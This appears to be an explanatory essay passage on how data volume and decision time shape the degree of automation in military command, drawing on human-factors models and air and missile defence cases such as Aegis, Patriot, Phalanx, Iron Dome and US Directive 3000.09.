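# How Data Volume and Decision Speed Determine the Appropriate Degree of Automation in Military Command

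## Levels and stages of automation in military command

Automation in military command means giving machines part of the work of learning what is happening, deciding what to do and carrying it out. The time available for this work can range from seconds to years. A ship's radar may detect an incoming missile only seconds before it hits, while a building may sit on a target list for years before anyone attacks it. The ship may be lost if its crew stops to discuss the missile, but the staff officers handling the building could usually take another week to check what is inside. When they don't, it is generally because someone wants the attack to happen sooner. Militaries use automated systems in both situations. Most of the vocabulary for discussing how much work of this kind a machine should do comes from engineers and psychologists, who have studied the question since the 1970s.

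### From sensing to action

The US military defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over the forces assigned to a mission. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) point out in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that issuing an order comes late in this process. The commander and staff first gather and analyse information, take stock of their resources and make a plan. Once the order is issued, they coordinate the units involved, watch the results and judge whether the plan worked. US Marine Corps doctrine summarises this process as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. The sequence is a loop because every action changes the situation that the commander has to observe next.

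Command has always involved more work than one person could do. Between the two world wars, general staffs grew larger and more complex because faster machines and longer distances gave them more information to process. Automation continues this division of labour by giving software tasks that junior officers once did with maps and telephones. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but they think deciding will still require human judgment and professional experience.

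### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale for measuring automation comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote submersibles and their mechanical arms, and described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
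| 2–4 | Offers options: the full set at level 2, a short list at 3, a single suggestion at 4 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then reports: always at level 7, on request at 8, at its own discretion at 9 |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because the system no longer needs a person's approval to fire and will do so unless someone stops it. The sensors and software can be identical at both levels. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the American Patriot air defence system has both kinds of mode, and that crews have typically left it in the one that needs no approval.

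Sheridan, one of the scale's inventors, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes this remark and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, which called the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. One problem is that a single number cannot describe a system that searches for targets by itself but needs a person to turn a key before it can fire.

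### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, deal with this by dividing the task before rating it. They distinguish four stages:

1. Gathering information, which in a command includes pointing sensors and collecting reports.
2. Analysing it, for instance by combining several reports of one vehicle and predicting where it will go.
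3. Choosing an action.
4. Carrying the action out.

The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine does without a person. A machine can do nearly all of one stage and almost none of another, so the degree of automation consists of four settings, one for each stage.

A designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage, then asks whether the people who remain will have a manageable workload, still understand the situation, keep checking the machine and retain the skill to take over. Human performance comes first because automation, in the words of Parasuraman and colleagues, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The designer adjusts the levels accordingly, then applies secondary criteria, chiefly the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

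Cummings and colleagues describe risks in both too much and too little automation. With too much, operators lose skills and lose track of events, the machine may fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and people need time to diagnose the failure before they can take control. With too little, routine work overloads operators under time pressure, and their biases and inconsistencies go uncorrected.

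Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) applied the model to military command in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. They recommend automating the first two stages heavily if necessary, but keeping automation of the choice of action at a moderate level unless the machine is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is. Their main evidence is an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants looked at a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. For some participants, the software only listed possible pairings with distances and other facts. For others, it ranked all the pairings, showed the best three, or named the single best one. The software's advice was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

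When the advice was right, participants chose more accurately, especially when the software recommended a single best pairing. Reliable recommendations also made them significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply under all three forms of recommendation, but not for participants who had only the list of facts. Accuracy fell further with the 80 percent software than with the 60 percent software, apparently because people who seldom see a mistake stop looking for one, a form of automation bias. An earlier study of air defence identification by Crocoll and Coury had also found that imperfect recommendations harmed performance more than imperfect information did.

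These were simulations, so the sizes of the effects may not be the same in a real headquarters. They still give a reason to treat the stages differently, because a machine that chooses the action saves the most time but also makes the mistakes that people are worst at catching.

### A worked example: the radar warning post

Suppose a radar post has to warn an air defence headquarters about suspicious aircraft near a border. The following numbers are invented, but a designer would reason the same way.

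At the first stage, the machine steers the beam, discards echoes from rain and birds, and tracks whatever is left. If it picks up 600 new objects an hour and an operator needs half a minute to examine each, that makes 300 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy five operators without a break. The second stage is therefore also highly automated. The machine compares each object with flight plans and transponder signals, estimates its course, and passes on the 40 it cannot identify, which one operator can examine in 20 minutes.

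The third stage is mostly manual. The software may display the possible responses (ignore the aircraft, call it by radio, raise a warning), but it does not rank them, and the officer on duty chooses. At the fourth stage, the officer acts on that choice by telephone.

This profile does fairly well on human performance. The workload is bearable, and an operator who examines 40 unusual cases an hour stays in practice. Reliability is a harder matter. An unnecessary alert takes half a minute of somebody's time, but an object the filter wrongly drops may do far more harm, since nobody looks at it again. A careful designer would therefore set the filter to send doubtful cases to the operator and keep the unfiltered picture available. A mistake at the last two stages could send armed fighters toward an airliner, which is a good reason to leave those stages to a person as long as there is time.

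THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, has relatively high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, so the crew keeps control of the launch. This is more automation in choosing an action than the same researchers generally recommend.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, tried the idea on control screens for a group of uncrewed naval boats. They built one version in which the human selects from tasks the software proposes, and another in which the software pursues goals and the human can intervene afterwards. Two naval experts worked through a scenario that grew steadily more urgent and preferred neither version throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, with more automation for observing than for deciding, and two further experts favoured different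 levels at different steps. Four experts are very few, and the design is still a concept, but their preference fits the four-stage model better than it fits a single number.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military debates more often use three broader categories based on the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, it acts without approval or a chance for a person to intervene. On the ten-level scale, level 5 puts the person in the loop, level 6 on the loop and level 10 out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 can be on or out of the loop, depending on whether the person can still reverse the action after learning of it. For example, a person can turn back a boat after learning that it has changed course, but cannot undo a missile strike.

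Writers do not always follow these definitions. At one level in the framework of van Tuijn and colleagues, the human selects a task, but the automation carries out its own proposal if the human makes no selection within a pre-programmed period. They class that human as in the loop, but by the definitions above the human is on the loop, because the automation proceeds if the human does not respond. A War on the Rocks article objects to the loop vocabulary altogether because it implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. It favours the term "human judgment", which people exercise when they authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon.

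Official standards take a similar approach. The Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons asks that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for appropriate judgment and care along with clear human responsibility, according to an essay on the Australian Army's website The Cove. None of these phrases specifies a level of automation or a position in the loop, so a commander could satisfy them with quite different machines.

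US Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into categories based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it emphasizes the choosing and acting stages of the four-stage model. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A *decision support system* gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the boundary between the two has moved, and that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself part of the weapon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* responds that tighter wording would be enough, but it also criticizes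 people for routinely using the existing categories interchangeably.

### Volume, time and deadlines

Two quantities drive most arguments for automating command. *Data volume* is the rate at which reports, images or alerts arrive, compared with the rate at which people can examine them. If λ items arrive per hour, each needs *m* minutes of attention and *n* people are on duty, the load on each person is

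λ*m* / 60*n*.

When the load exceeds 1, the backlog grows without limit. At the radar post with a single operator, the load is 5 without the machine's filter and one third with it. Operators' performance also declines before they run out of time. In a study that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, and their performance fell significantly at 16, whether the pace of events was slow or fast.

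The other quantity is time. *Available response time* runs from the detection of an event to the last moment a response can still work. *Human decision time* is how long people need to notice, assess, consult and decide. Suppose the radar post detects an aircraft 300 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, so that it will arrive in 20 minutes. If fighters need 12 minutes to take off and meet it, the available response time is 8 minutes, and an officer who needs 5 minutes to reach a decision can stay in the loop. If the aircraft is first detected at 200 kilometres, it will arrive in a little over 13 minutes, which leaves the officer about 80 seconds.

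Moving the officer from in the loop to on the loop would not solve that problem. Judging that a machine is wrong takes about as long as judging that it is right, so a person who has too little time to approve usually has too little time to veto. Cummings and colleagues criticize Patriot's automatic mode for this reason, arguing that its veto period of about 15 seconds is too short to sort out false targets or tell friend from foe. The change does ensure that the weapon fires if the officer has not decided in time, which may save lives when the target is a real missile but may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

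The source of a deadline also matters. Physics or an enemy's action sets an *imposed deadline*, such as the time before a missile arrives or a mobile launcher drives off. A command sets a *chosen deadline* through its own plan or tempo, as when it fixes the hour of an offensive or the number of targets it wants to strike each day. A deadline is imposed if waiting would make the response fail, and chosen if waiting would only delay the plan.

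The test does not settle every case, since a headquarters may keep up a high tempo so that the enemy cannot recover, and slowing down would then be a military disadvantage. A commander can weigh that disadvantage against the value of another check, but cannot do so when a missile is already in flight. The deadline set by a veto timer can also be a choice. If a designer gives the operator 20 seconds when the threat would allow 60, the software has created the shortage of time.

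### The basic claim and its early form

This vocabulary makes it possible to examine the claim that the more data a command receives and the less time it has to respond, the more of its work machines should do. *Force Management Decision Requirements for Air Force Tactical Command and Control* (Wohl, 1981) made an early case for this claim. Modern weapons, sensors and tactics had raised the rate at which information reached air force commanders, and Wohl concluded that they needed "selective but extensive application of automation" to reach timely and appropriate decisions. To determine where to apply it, Wohl classified these commanders' decisions and identified the processing each kind required and the errors that arose during that processing.

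Wohl wanted selective automation that would assist commanders and their staffs, who would go on making the decisions. The four-stage model helps explain why this distinction between assisting and deciding holds up. High data volume is a reason to automate gathering and analysis, where the backlog forms. It is not in itself a reason to let a machine choose a target, because a person can choose among a few well-prepared cases however many reports went into them. Only a shortage of response time bears directly on whether to automate the last two stages, and then only if the command cannot move the deadline.

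In Wohl's account, a faster battlefield calls for automation, but more recent accounts often describe automation as making the battlefield faster. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes AI across command, surveillance and weapons as decisively transforming the tempo of operations. Both can be true, in which case a military that automates to keep up also helps to create the pace it is trying to match. Simonetti and Tripodi extend the worry to political leaders, who might use faster systems to start preemptive or preventive wars "not because they must but because they can".

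### Shneiderman's objection

The ten-level scale is based on the assumption that each step gives the machine more control and the person less. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects this and treats automation and human control as two separate axes, so a system can be high or low on both. A surgical robot is highly automated, and it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than an unaided hand could. Shneiderman's example of a system that is low on both is a land mine, which has hardly any automation, yet nobody controls whom it kills once it is in the ground.

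Shneiderman's criticism goes too far in claiming that even the four-stage model presents full automation as the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a way to decide when to stop short of full automation, and Parasuraman later advised stopping short of it when choosing actions in military command. The criticism is still right that a high degree of automation does not by itself determine how much control people keep, and a designer has to address both. For the building on the target list, software could search years of imagery while analysts open any picture, change the search and reject its conclusions. If a command gives them no means or time to do so, that is a separate decision, which the volume of imagery does not justify.

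Shneiderman accepts that some tasks leave no time for human intervention. He groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers as systems with high automation and low human control, and asks that they be designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use. People can also exercise some control beforehand. A crew can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers and what speed and course count as a threat. Van Tuijn and colleagues would let planners fix, before a mission begins, which actions require human approval. Such limits depend on the foresight of the people who set them, because an airliner that strays into the covered sector at the wrong speed can meet the same criteria as a missile.

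## Response time in air and missile defence

Militaries give machines more authority to fire in air and missile defence than almost anywhere else, mainly because missiles leave people so little time to respond. A ship's officers can estimate this time in advance from the height of their radar, the missile's speed and altitude, and how long their own weapon takes to reach the missile.

### Calculating the time left for a person

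Because the Earth is curved, a ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. If the radar stands *a* metres above the water and the missile flies at *b* metres, this happens at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 (√*a* + √*b*).

The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downward and so extends their reach. A radar 20 metres high can detect a missile flying at 5 metres up to about 27.6 kilometres away.

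The crew cannot use all of that distance. The interceptor has to hit the missile while it is still some way off, since wreckage moving at hundreds of metres per second can wreck a ship too. Some of the time also goes to the equipment, which has to establish a track, launch the interceptor and fly it to the target. If *D* is the detection range, *L* the last useful intercept range, *v* the closing speed and *s* the time for tracking, launch and flight, a person has

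*T* = (*D* − *L*) / *v* − *s*.

Suppose *L* is 5 kilometres and *s* is 17 seconds, made up of 5 for tracking, 2 for launch and 10 for the interceptor's flight. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the usable 22.6 kilometres in 75 seconds, which leaves a person about 58 seconds to decide. A supersonic missile at 900 metres per second covers it in 25 seconds and leaves 8, and one at about 1,330 metres per second leaves no time at all. Tripling the speed from 300 to 900 metres per second cuts the decision time to about a seventh because the 17 seconds are fixed.

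A trained crew can check a track against the flight schedule and try a radio call in 58 seconds, but an officer with only 8 seconds can do little more than accept what the screen shows. If several missiles arrive together, the crew also has to divide its time among them.

| Attack | Time before the last useful launch | Time per object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missile at 300 m/s | 58 s | 58 s |
| 10 missiles at 300 m/s | 58 s | 5.8 s |
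| 1 missile at 900 m/s | 8 s | 8 s |
| 10 missiles at 900 m/s | 8 s | 0.8 s |
| 100 drones at 50 m/s | 18 min | 11 s |

The last row keeps the same radar, cut-off and 17 seconds, but replaces the missiles with propeller drones flying at an altitude of 100 metres, which the radar can detect from about 60 kilometres. One drone would leave the crew nearly 18 minutes. A hundred would leave about as much time per drone as the crew has for a single supersonic missile, so a large number of targets can make time short even when each one is slow.

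Dividing the time equally is a simplification, because several people can work in parallel and objects seldom arrive in the same second. A crew can also decide once for a whole group by adopting a rule, for instance that everything approaching from a certain direction above a certain speed is hostile. The automatic modes of these weapons also work by applying such rules.

The defender also has some influence over the deadline. If an aircraft carries the radar at 8,000 metres, the horizon for the same low missile moves out to about 378 kilometres. If the missile starts that far away and the radar can distinguish it from the waves, a person has about 20 minutes to respond to a missile flying at 300 metres per second and more than 6 minutes at 900. A ship's crew without such an aircraft must accept a deadline set partly by earlier decisions about how many radar aircraft to buy.

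### Aegis and its modes

Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard air defence system, combines a long-range radar, computers and several types of missile. The crew controls how much is automated by switching on *doctrines*, stored rules that the computer applies to the objects it tracks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the main settings, listed here from least to most automated.

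| Setting | What the machine does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Labels each one friendly, unknown or hostile |
| IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Queries transponders in a set area, labels tracks, removes clutter from the display | Chooses which of these rules to switch on, and decides about firing |
| Auto SM | Also picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Orders each engagement |
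| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

IFF stands for identification friend or foe, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. SM is the Standard Missile, the interceptor that Aegis ships fire at aircraft and missiles.

When all the doctrines are switched on and the radar picks up an object, the computer starts a track. If the track looks like weather, the computer removes it. Otherwise it sends an IFF query and assigns an identity based on the reply and the object's position, speed and course. If the result meets the Auto-Special parameters, the ship fires automatically, with a person on the loop. Under Auto SM, the computer stops just before firing and issues an alert, and a person in the loop gives the order.

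Once Auto-Special is switched on with its parameters set, the crew can have even less time to halt an engagement than the 58 or 8 seconds in the table, which are the longest a crew could wait before launching. An automatic mode can fire as soon as it has a firm track. Firing early may leave time for a second shot at a slower missile if the first one misses, but it also reduces the time in which somebody could notice that the target is an airliner.

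In practice, the Navy has leaned toward human decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify a track, and that they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned crews that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer. If time was short, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy. Under this guidance, a shortage of time reduced the amount of checking and made an unanswered query a reason to shoot rather than to investigate.

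The US Army's Patriot system has nearly the same functions as the Navy's Aegis, but the Army took the opposite approach to automation. Its guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time for decisions. The two services face somewhat different threats, but Kahn and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to training, staffing and doctrine. The time available can rule out a slow human decision, but where there is a minute or so, the organisation still chooses between manual and automatic engagement.

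Ships like these had their longest recent test in and around the Red Sea. Between October 2023 and January 2025, US warships fired about 200 Standard Missiles and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns at Houthi missiles and drones, by the Navy's count, and none of the attacks hit a US warship. This record is good evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for its most automated mode, because the totals do not separate automatic shots from manual ones and many of the targets were slow drones that gave crews time to think.

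### Phalanx at sea and on land

Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. It fires up to 75 rounds a second and is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds, and one at 900 metres per second covers it in less than two, so the crew has to make most of its decisions about using the gun before the missile comes within range.

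In automatic mode the machine carries out all four stages. The search radar finds an object, and the computer checks whether its speed and course make it a threat to the ship. The tracking radar then follows both the object and the stream of bullets, measures the gap between them and corrects the aim until they meet. When the radar indicates that the target has broken up or turned away, the gun stops firing and the system searches for the next target. The system does not use IFF, so it cannot identify a friendly aircraft by its transponder reply and may fire on one that approaches like a missile.

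The crew sets the mode and the directions in which the gun may not fire. In manual mode the machine does the same work as in automatic mode, but a sailor has to press the button to fire. In automatic mode a sailor can order it to hold fire at any moment, but a burst lasts only seconds, so the order may come after the bullets have been fired.

In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, after the missile had got past the ship's longer-range defences. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. The officers on duty did not recognise the attack until very late, so even if the Phalanx had been switched on, it might not have helped much if it had needed their approval to fire.

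The Phalanx has also hit friendly forces by accident. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Neither accident killed anyone. Both happened when a friendly ship or aircraft was close to the gun's target.

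The US Army mounted the same gun on trailers and sent it to Iraq from 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Separate radars detect the launch and calculate where the round will land. If it will land inside the base, loudspeakers tell people to take cover while the gun turns toward the incoming round. Soldiers mark off sectors where the gun may not fire and watch for friendly aircraft, and they can withhold fire if one appears. Shells that miss destroy themselves in the air so that they do not fall on neighbouring streets.

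The land version shot down well over a hundred rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq, by the Army's count. Its targets are easier to identify than those at sea. A mortar round rises and falls along a curve that no aircraft follows, so a person can add little to the radar's identification. The soldier's remaining task is to judge whether anything else is in the line of fire.

### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

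Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends against large numbers of cheap rockets with a limited supply of expensive interceptors. Its radar detects a launch and tracks the first part of the flight. An unguided rocket then coasts under gravity and air resistance, so the computer can predict the point of impact within seconds. The system lets the rocket fall if it is heading for a field or the sea, but calculates an intercept and prepares a launch if it is heading for a town or military base. The same track can set off sirens, which give people in Sderot, the Israeli town closest to Gaza, about 15 seconds to reach shelter.

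Commanders map the protected areas in advance and decide how many interceptors to use against a threat. Public descriptions generally include a soldier at the console who can approve or stop a launch, though the system can also work automatically. In either mode, the computer has already simplified the problem the soldier sees. Nobody has time to recalculate a trajectory by hand, and a rocket that the computer has marked as harmless will land before anyone could review the decision.

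The Israeli military's figures for the eight-day conflict of November 2012 show how much this filter reduces the number of rockets to intercept. Of the 1,506 rockets fired from Gaza, 875 landed in open areas, 152 failed at launch, 58 came down in built-up areas, and Iron Dome intercepted 421. The defence needed to deal with only the last two groups, which were fewer than 500 rockets, about a third of the total, and it stopped nearly 90 percent of them. The American physicist Theodore Postol disputed this success rate, arguing from videos that many interceptors approached at angles from which they could hardly have destroyed the warhead. Even if he is right, the defence could still ignore about two thirds of the rockets.

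Choosing which rockets to ignore belongs to the third stage of the four-stage model, deciding on an action, where Parasuraman and colleagues advise only moderate automation unless the machine is extremely reliable. The machine has an advantage here that it would lack in most command decisions, because an unguided rocket's flight follows known physics and maps show where people live. Ignoring a rocket by mistake can kill people, while a mistaken launch usually wastes an interceptor and scatters some debris, so a careful commander draws the protected areas somewhat larger than the towns.

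In October 2023 Hamas fired thousands of rockets within hours, and some of those aimed at towns got through. Better prediction by the filter could not have helped once there were more dangerous rockets than the batteries could engage at one time.

### Mass drone attacks and interceptor drones

Drones make the calculation that Iron Dome depends on less reliable. A drone under power can turn at any point, so a computer cannot predict from its current course where it will land, and the defence has to treat far more of them as threats. Russia exploits this by mixing cheap decoys among its armed drones. On the night of 7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 drones and decoys, the largest attack of the war until then, and reported stopping 747 of them, or 92 percent. More than 50 drones still reached their targets.

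The drones attacking Ukraine are mostly propeller aircraft of the Iranian Shahed type, which cruise at around 50 metres per second. Many spend hours in Ukrainian airspace, so Ukraine has time to keep people in the decision, and its defence involves many of them. Commanders use a shared picture from acoustic sensors and radars to assign targets to gun crews on trucks, helicopters, missile batteries and jammers. Israel had even more time during its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. Iran launched about a thousand drones from more than a thousand kilometres away, and Israel reported stopping nearly all of them, many with crewed aircraft. In both countries, automation helped most with detecting the drones and distributing the work. Shaheds are slow enough that their speed does not justify removing the person who approves the shot.

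Interceptor drones, which Ukraine began to use in quantity in 2025, show where the pressure for more automation comes from. A typical model is a small quadcopter that flies somewhat faster than a Shahed and costs a few thousand dollars, compared with about $4 million for a Patriot interceptor. A radar operator directs the pilot toward the target. The pilot finds it with the drone's camera and steers the drone into it, though on some models software does the steering for the last few hundred metres. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited interceptor drones with most of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv in February 2026.

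Each interceptor occupies a pilot for several minutes. If 100 drones cross a district in ten minutes and each interception takes five minutes, the district needs 50 pilots working continuously, even if every attempt succeeds. If software flies the interceptor to the target and a person only has to confirm what the camera shows, at one minute each, ten people can do the work. Automating the flight therefore reduces the number of people needed by 80% without automating the choice of target.

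Jamming is a separate reason to automate. War on the Rocks cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that AI-enabled weapons become necessary when electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. A pilot who has lost the video link cannot confirm a target, however much time remains. An interceptor can solve this at little risk by continuing on its own toward a drone the pilot has already chosen. Letting it search for a new target after losing the link requires much more trust, because it has to distinguish a Shahed from other objects in the air.

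Slow drones can also leave defenders very little time if they are launched nearby. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters smuggled there in trucks. Just Security notes that operators selected the final targets, while the drones could adjust their paths without a radio signal. A quadcopter that takes off 3 kilometres from a parked bomber and flies towards it at 25 metres per second is within 500 metres after 100 seconds. In that time, the guards must detect it, distinguish it from birds and perhaps their own side's drones, and hit it.

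The US military has responded partly by trying to buy defences faster. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a counter-drone directive. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Delay can leave a base undefended for months, but officials still choose the deadline for approving a weapon, regardless of how fast the drones fly.

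### Four conditions, and what crowded airspace does to them

The case for letting a machine fire is strongest for these systems because four conditions tend to occur together. The target is distinctive, such as a mortar round in its arc or a missile flying a few metres above the sea. Targets of this kind rarely carry civilians. The defensive weapon protects a bounded area and reaches only a limited distance beyond it. Finally, the attack sets the deadline, and a crew that keeps deliberating will probably lose the ship.

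An imposed deadline is not enough without the other three conditions. A checkpoint guard may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a threat, but the car may be carrying a family, and a frightened driver can behave much like an attacker. Speed does not identify a target either, since an object flying at 250 metres per second may be a cruise missile or a passenger jet.

The US Army deployed Patriot for the 2003 invasion of Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts. In the first 30 days of combat there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. With so many more sorties than attacks, even a small error rate matters a great deal. A system that correctly identified all nine attacks but mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a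 missile would produce about four false targets, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly. If there had been only 400 sorties, the same system would probably have produced no false targets.

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and the Army later changed its rules. According to Brookings, the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews could use either mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars), and typically used the automatic one. This is sensible up to a point. A cruise missile near the ground may leave less time to respond than a ballistic missile that radar detects high above the atmosphere, but it looks far more like an aircraft, and the Army gave that resemblance more weight than the time available.

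The rule still depends on the system classifying objects correctly. One of the two aircraft, a British Tornado, was shot down because the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, one of the classes for which the later rule still permits automatic fire. Restricting automation to distinctive targets helps only if the sensor can measure what distinguishes them and independent evidence, such as a flight plan or a working transponder, can be used to override a wrong classification.

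Human control does not guarantee a better result. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Gettysburg had spent the preceding hours defending against Houthi drones and missiles, and the carrier was recovering its aircraft nearby. In 1988 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Where friendly or civilian aircraft share airspace with possible threats, both people and machines make fatal errors. The more useful remedies are often flight corridors, shared radar data and tested transponders, because they reduce the number of objects that are hard to identify.

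Sometimes the defender can also wait before firing. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses whom Brookings cites, recommends "tactical patience" for uncrewed systems, which can move closer and look again because nobody dies if the enemy destroys them. A crew defending itself cannot accept that risk as readily. Losing an uncrewed boat may still matter to a campaign, but a commander could accept the loss to avoid shooting down an airliner.

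### US Directive 3000.09

US policy exempts this kind of defence from the senior review required for most autonomous weapons. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve those weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they protect an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. "Time-critical" and "saturation" correspond to the two pressures in the table above, too little time for one object and too many objects for the time available.

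The other words of the exemption roughly match the conditions that make missile defence a strong case for automation. "Materiel" excludes weapons that select people as targets, "local" limits the area, and "operator-supervised" means that somebody can intervene. However, an attacking aircraft is materiel even with a pilot inside, and so is an airliner that a radar has misidentified. The exemption also sets no threshold for response time or number of attackers, and no distance at which defence stops being local. A Phalanx on a destroyer clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a network of interceptor drones that pursues targets across a whole province does, especially since the directive allows the weapon to be located away from the installation it defends.

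The current text also waives senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The 2012 version limited the exemption to the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The extension to uncrewed platforms is the least convincing part of the exemption because, as Lewis argues, a machine defending another machine can more often wait. The provision also does not require the attack to be time-critical.

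Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general rules. Designers must test them in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and give operators clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or obtain further input from an operator. Before development and again before fielding, officials must document why the weapon qualifies for the exemption. None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the standard of human judgment doesn't either.

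The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires annual reviews after that, which CSIS notes puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, with the January 2023 text in force. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline.

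The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. When a gun fires at a missile two seconds away, the only possible corrective action is to change the settings before the next attack, so an updated directive would need to explain what control requires at that speed.

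In a letter, US senator Gallego (2026) objected that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had adequately studied the danger to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, in the hope that a host country would then restrict American bases or overflights. Air defence is open to such manipulation because an enemy that learns which speeds and courses trigger automatic fire can try to make a friendly aircraft match them.

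Congress has some influence over the outcome. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Congressional Research Service explains that an existing statute requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describe it and give the reasons. This requirement would apply if the department widened the exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks.

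## Data volume and the capacity of analysts

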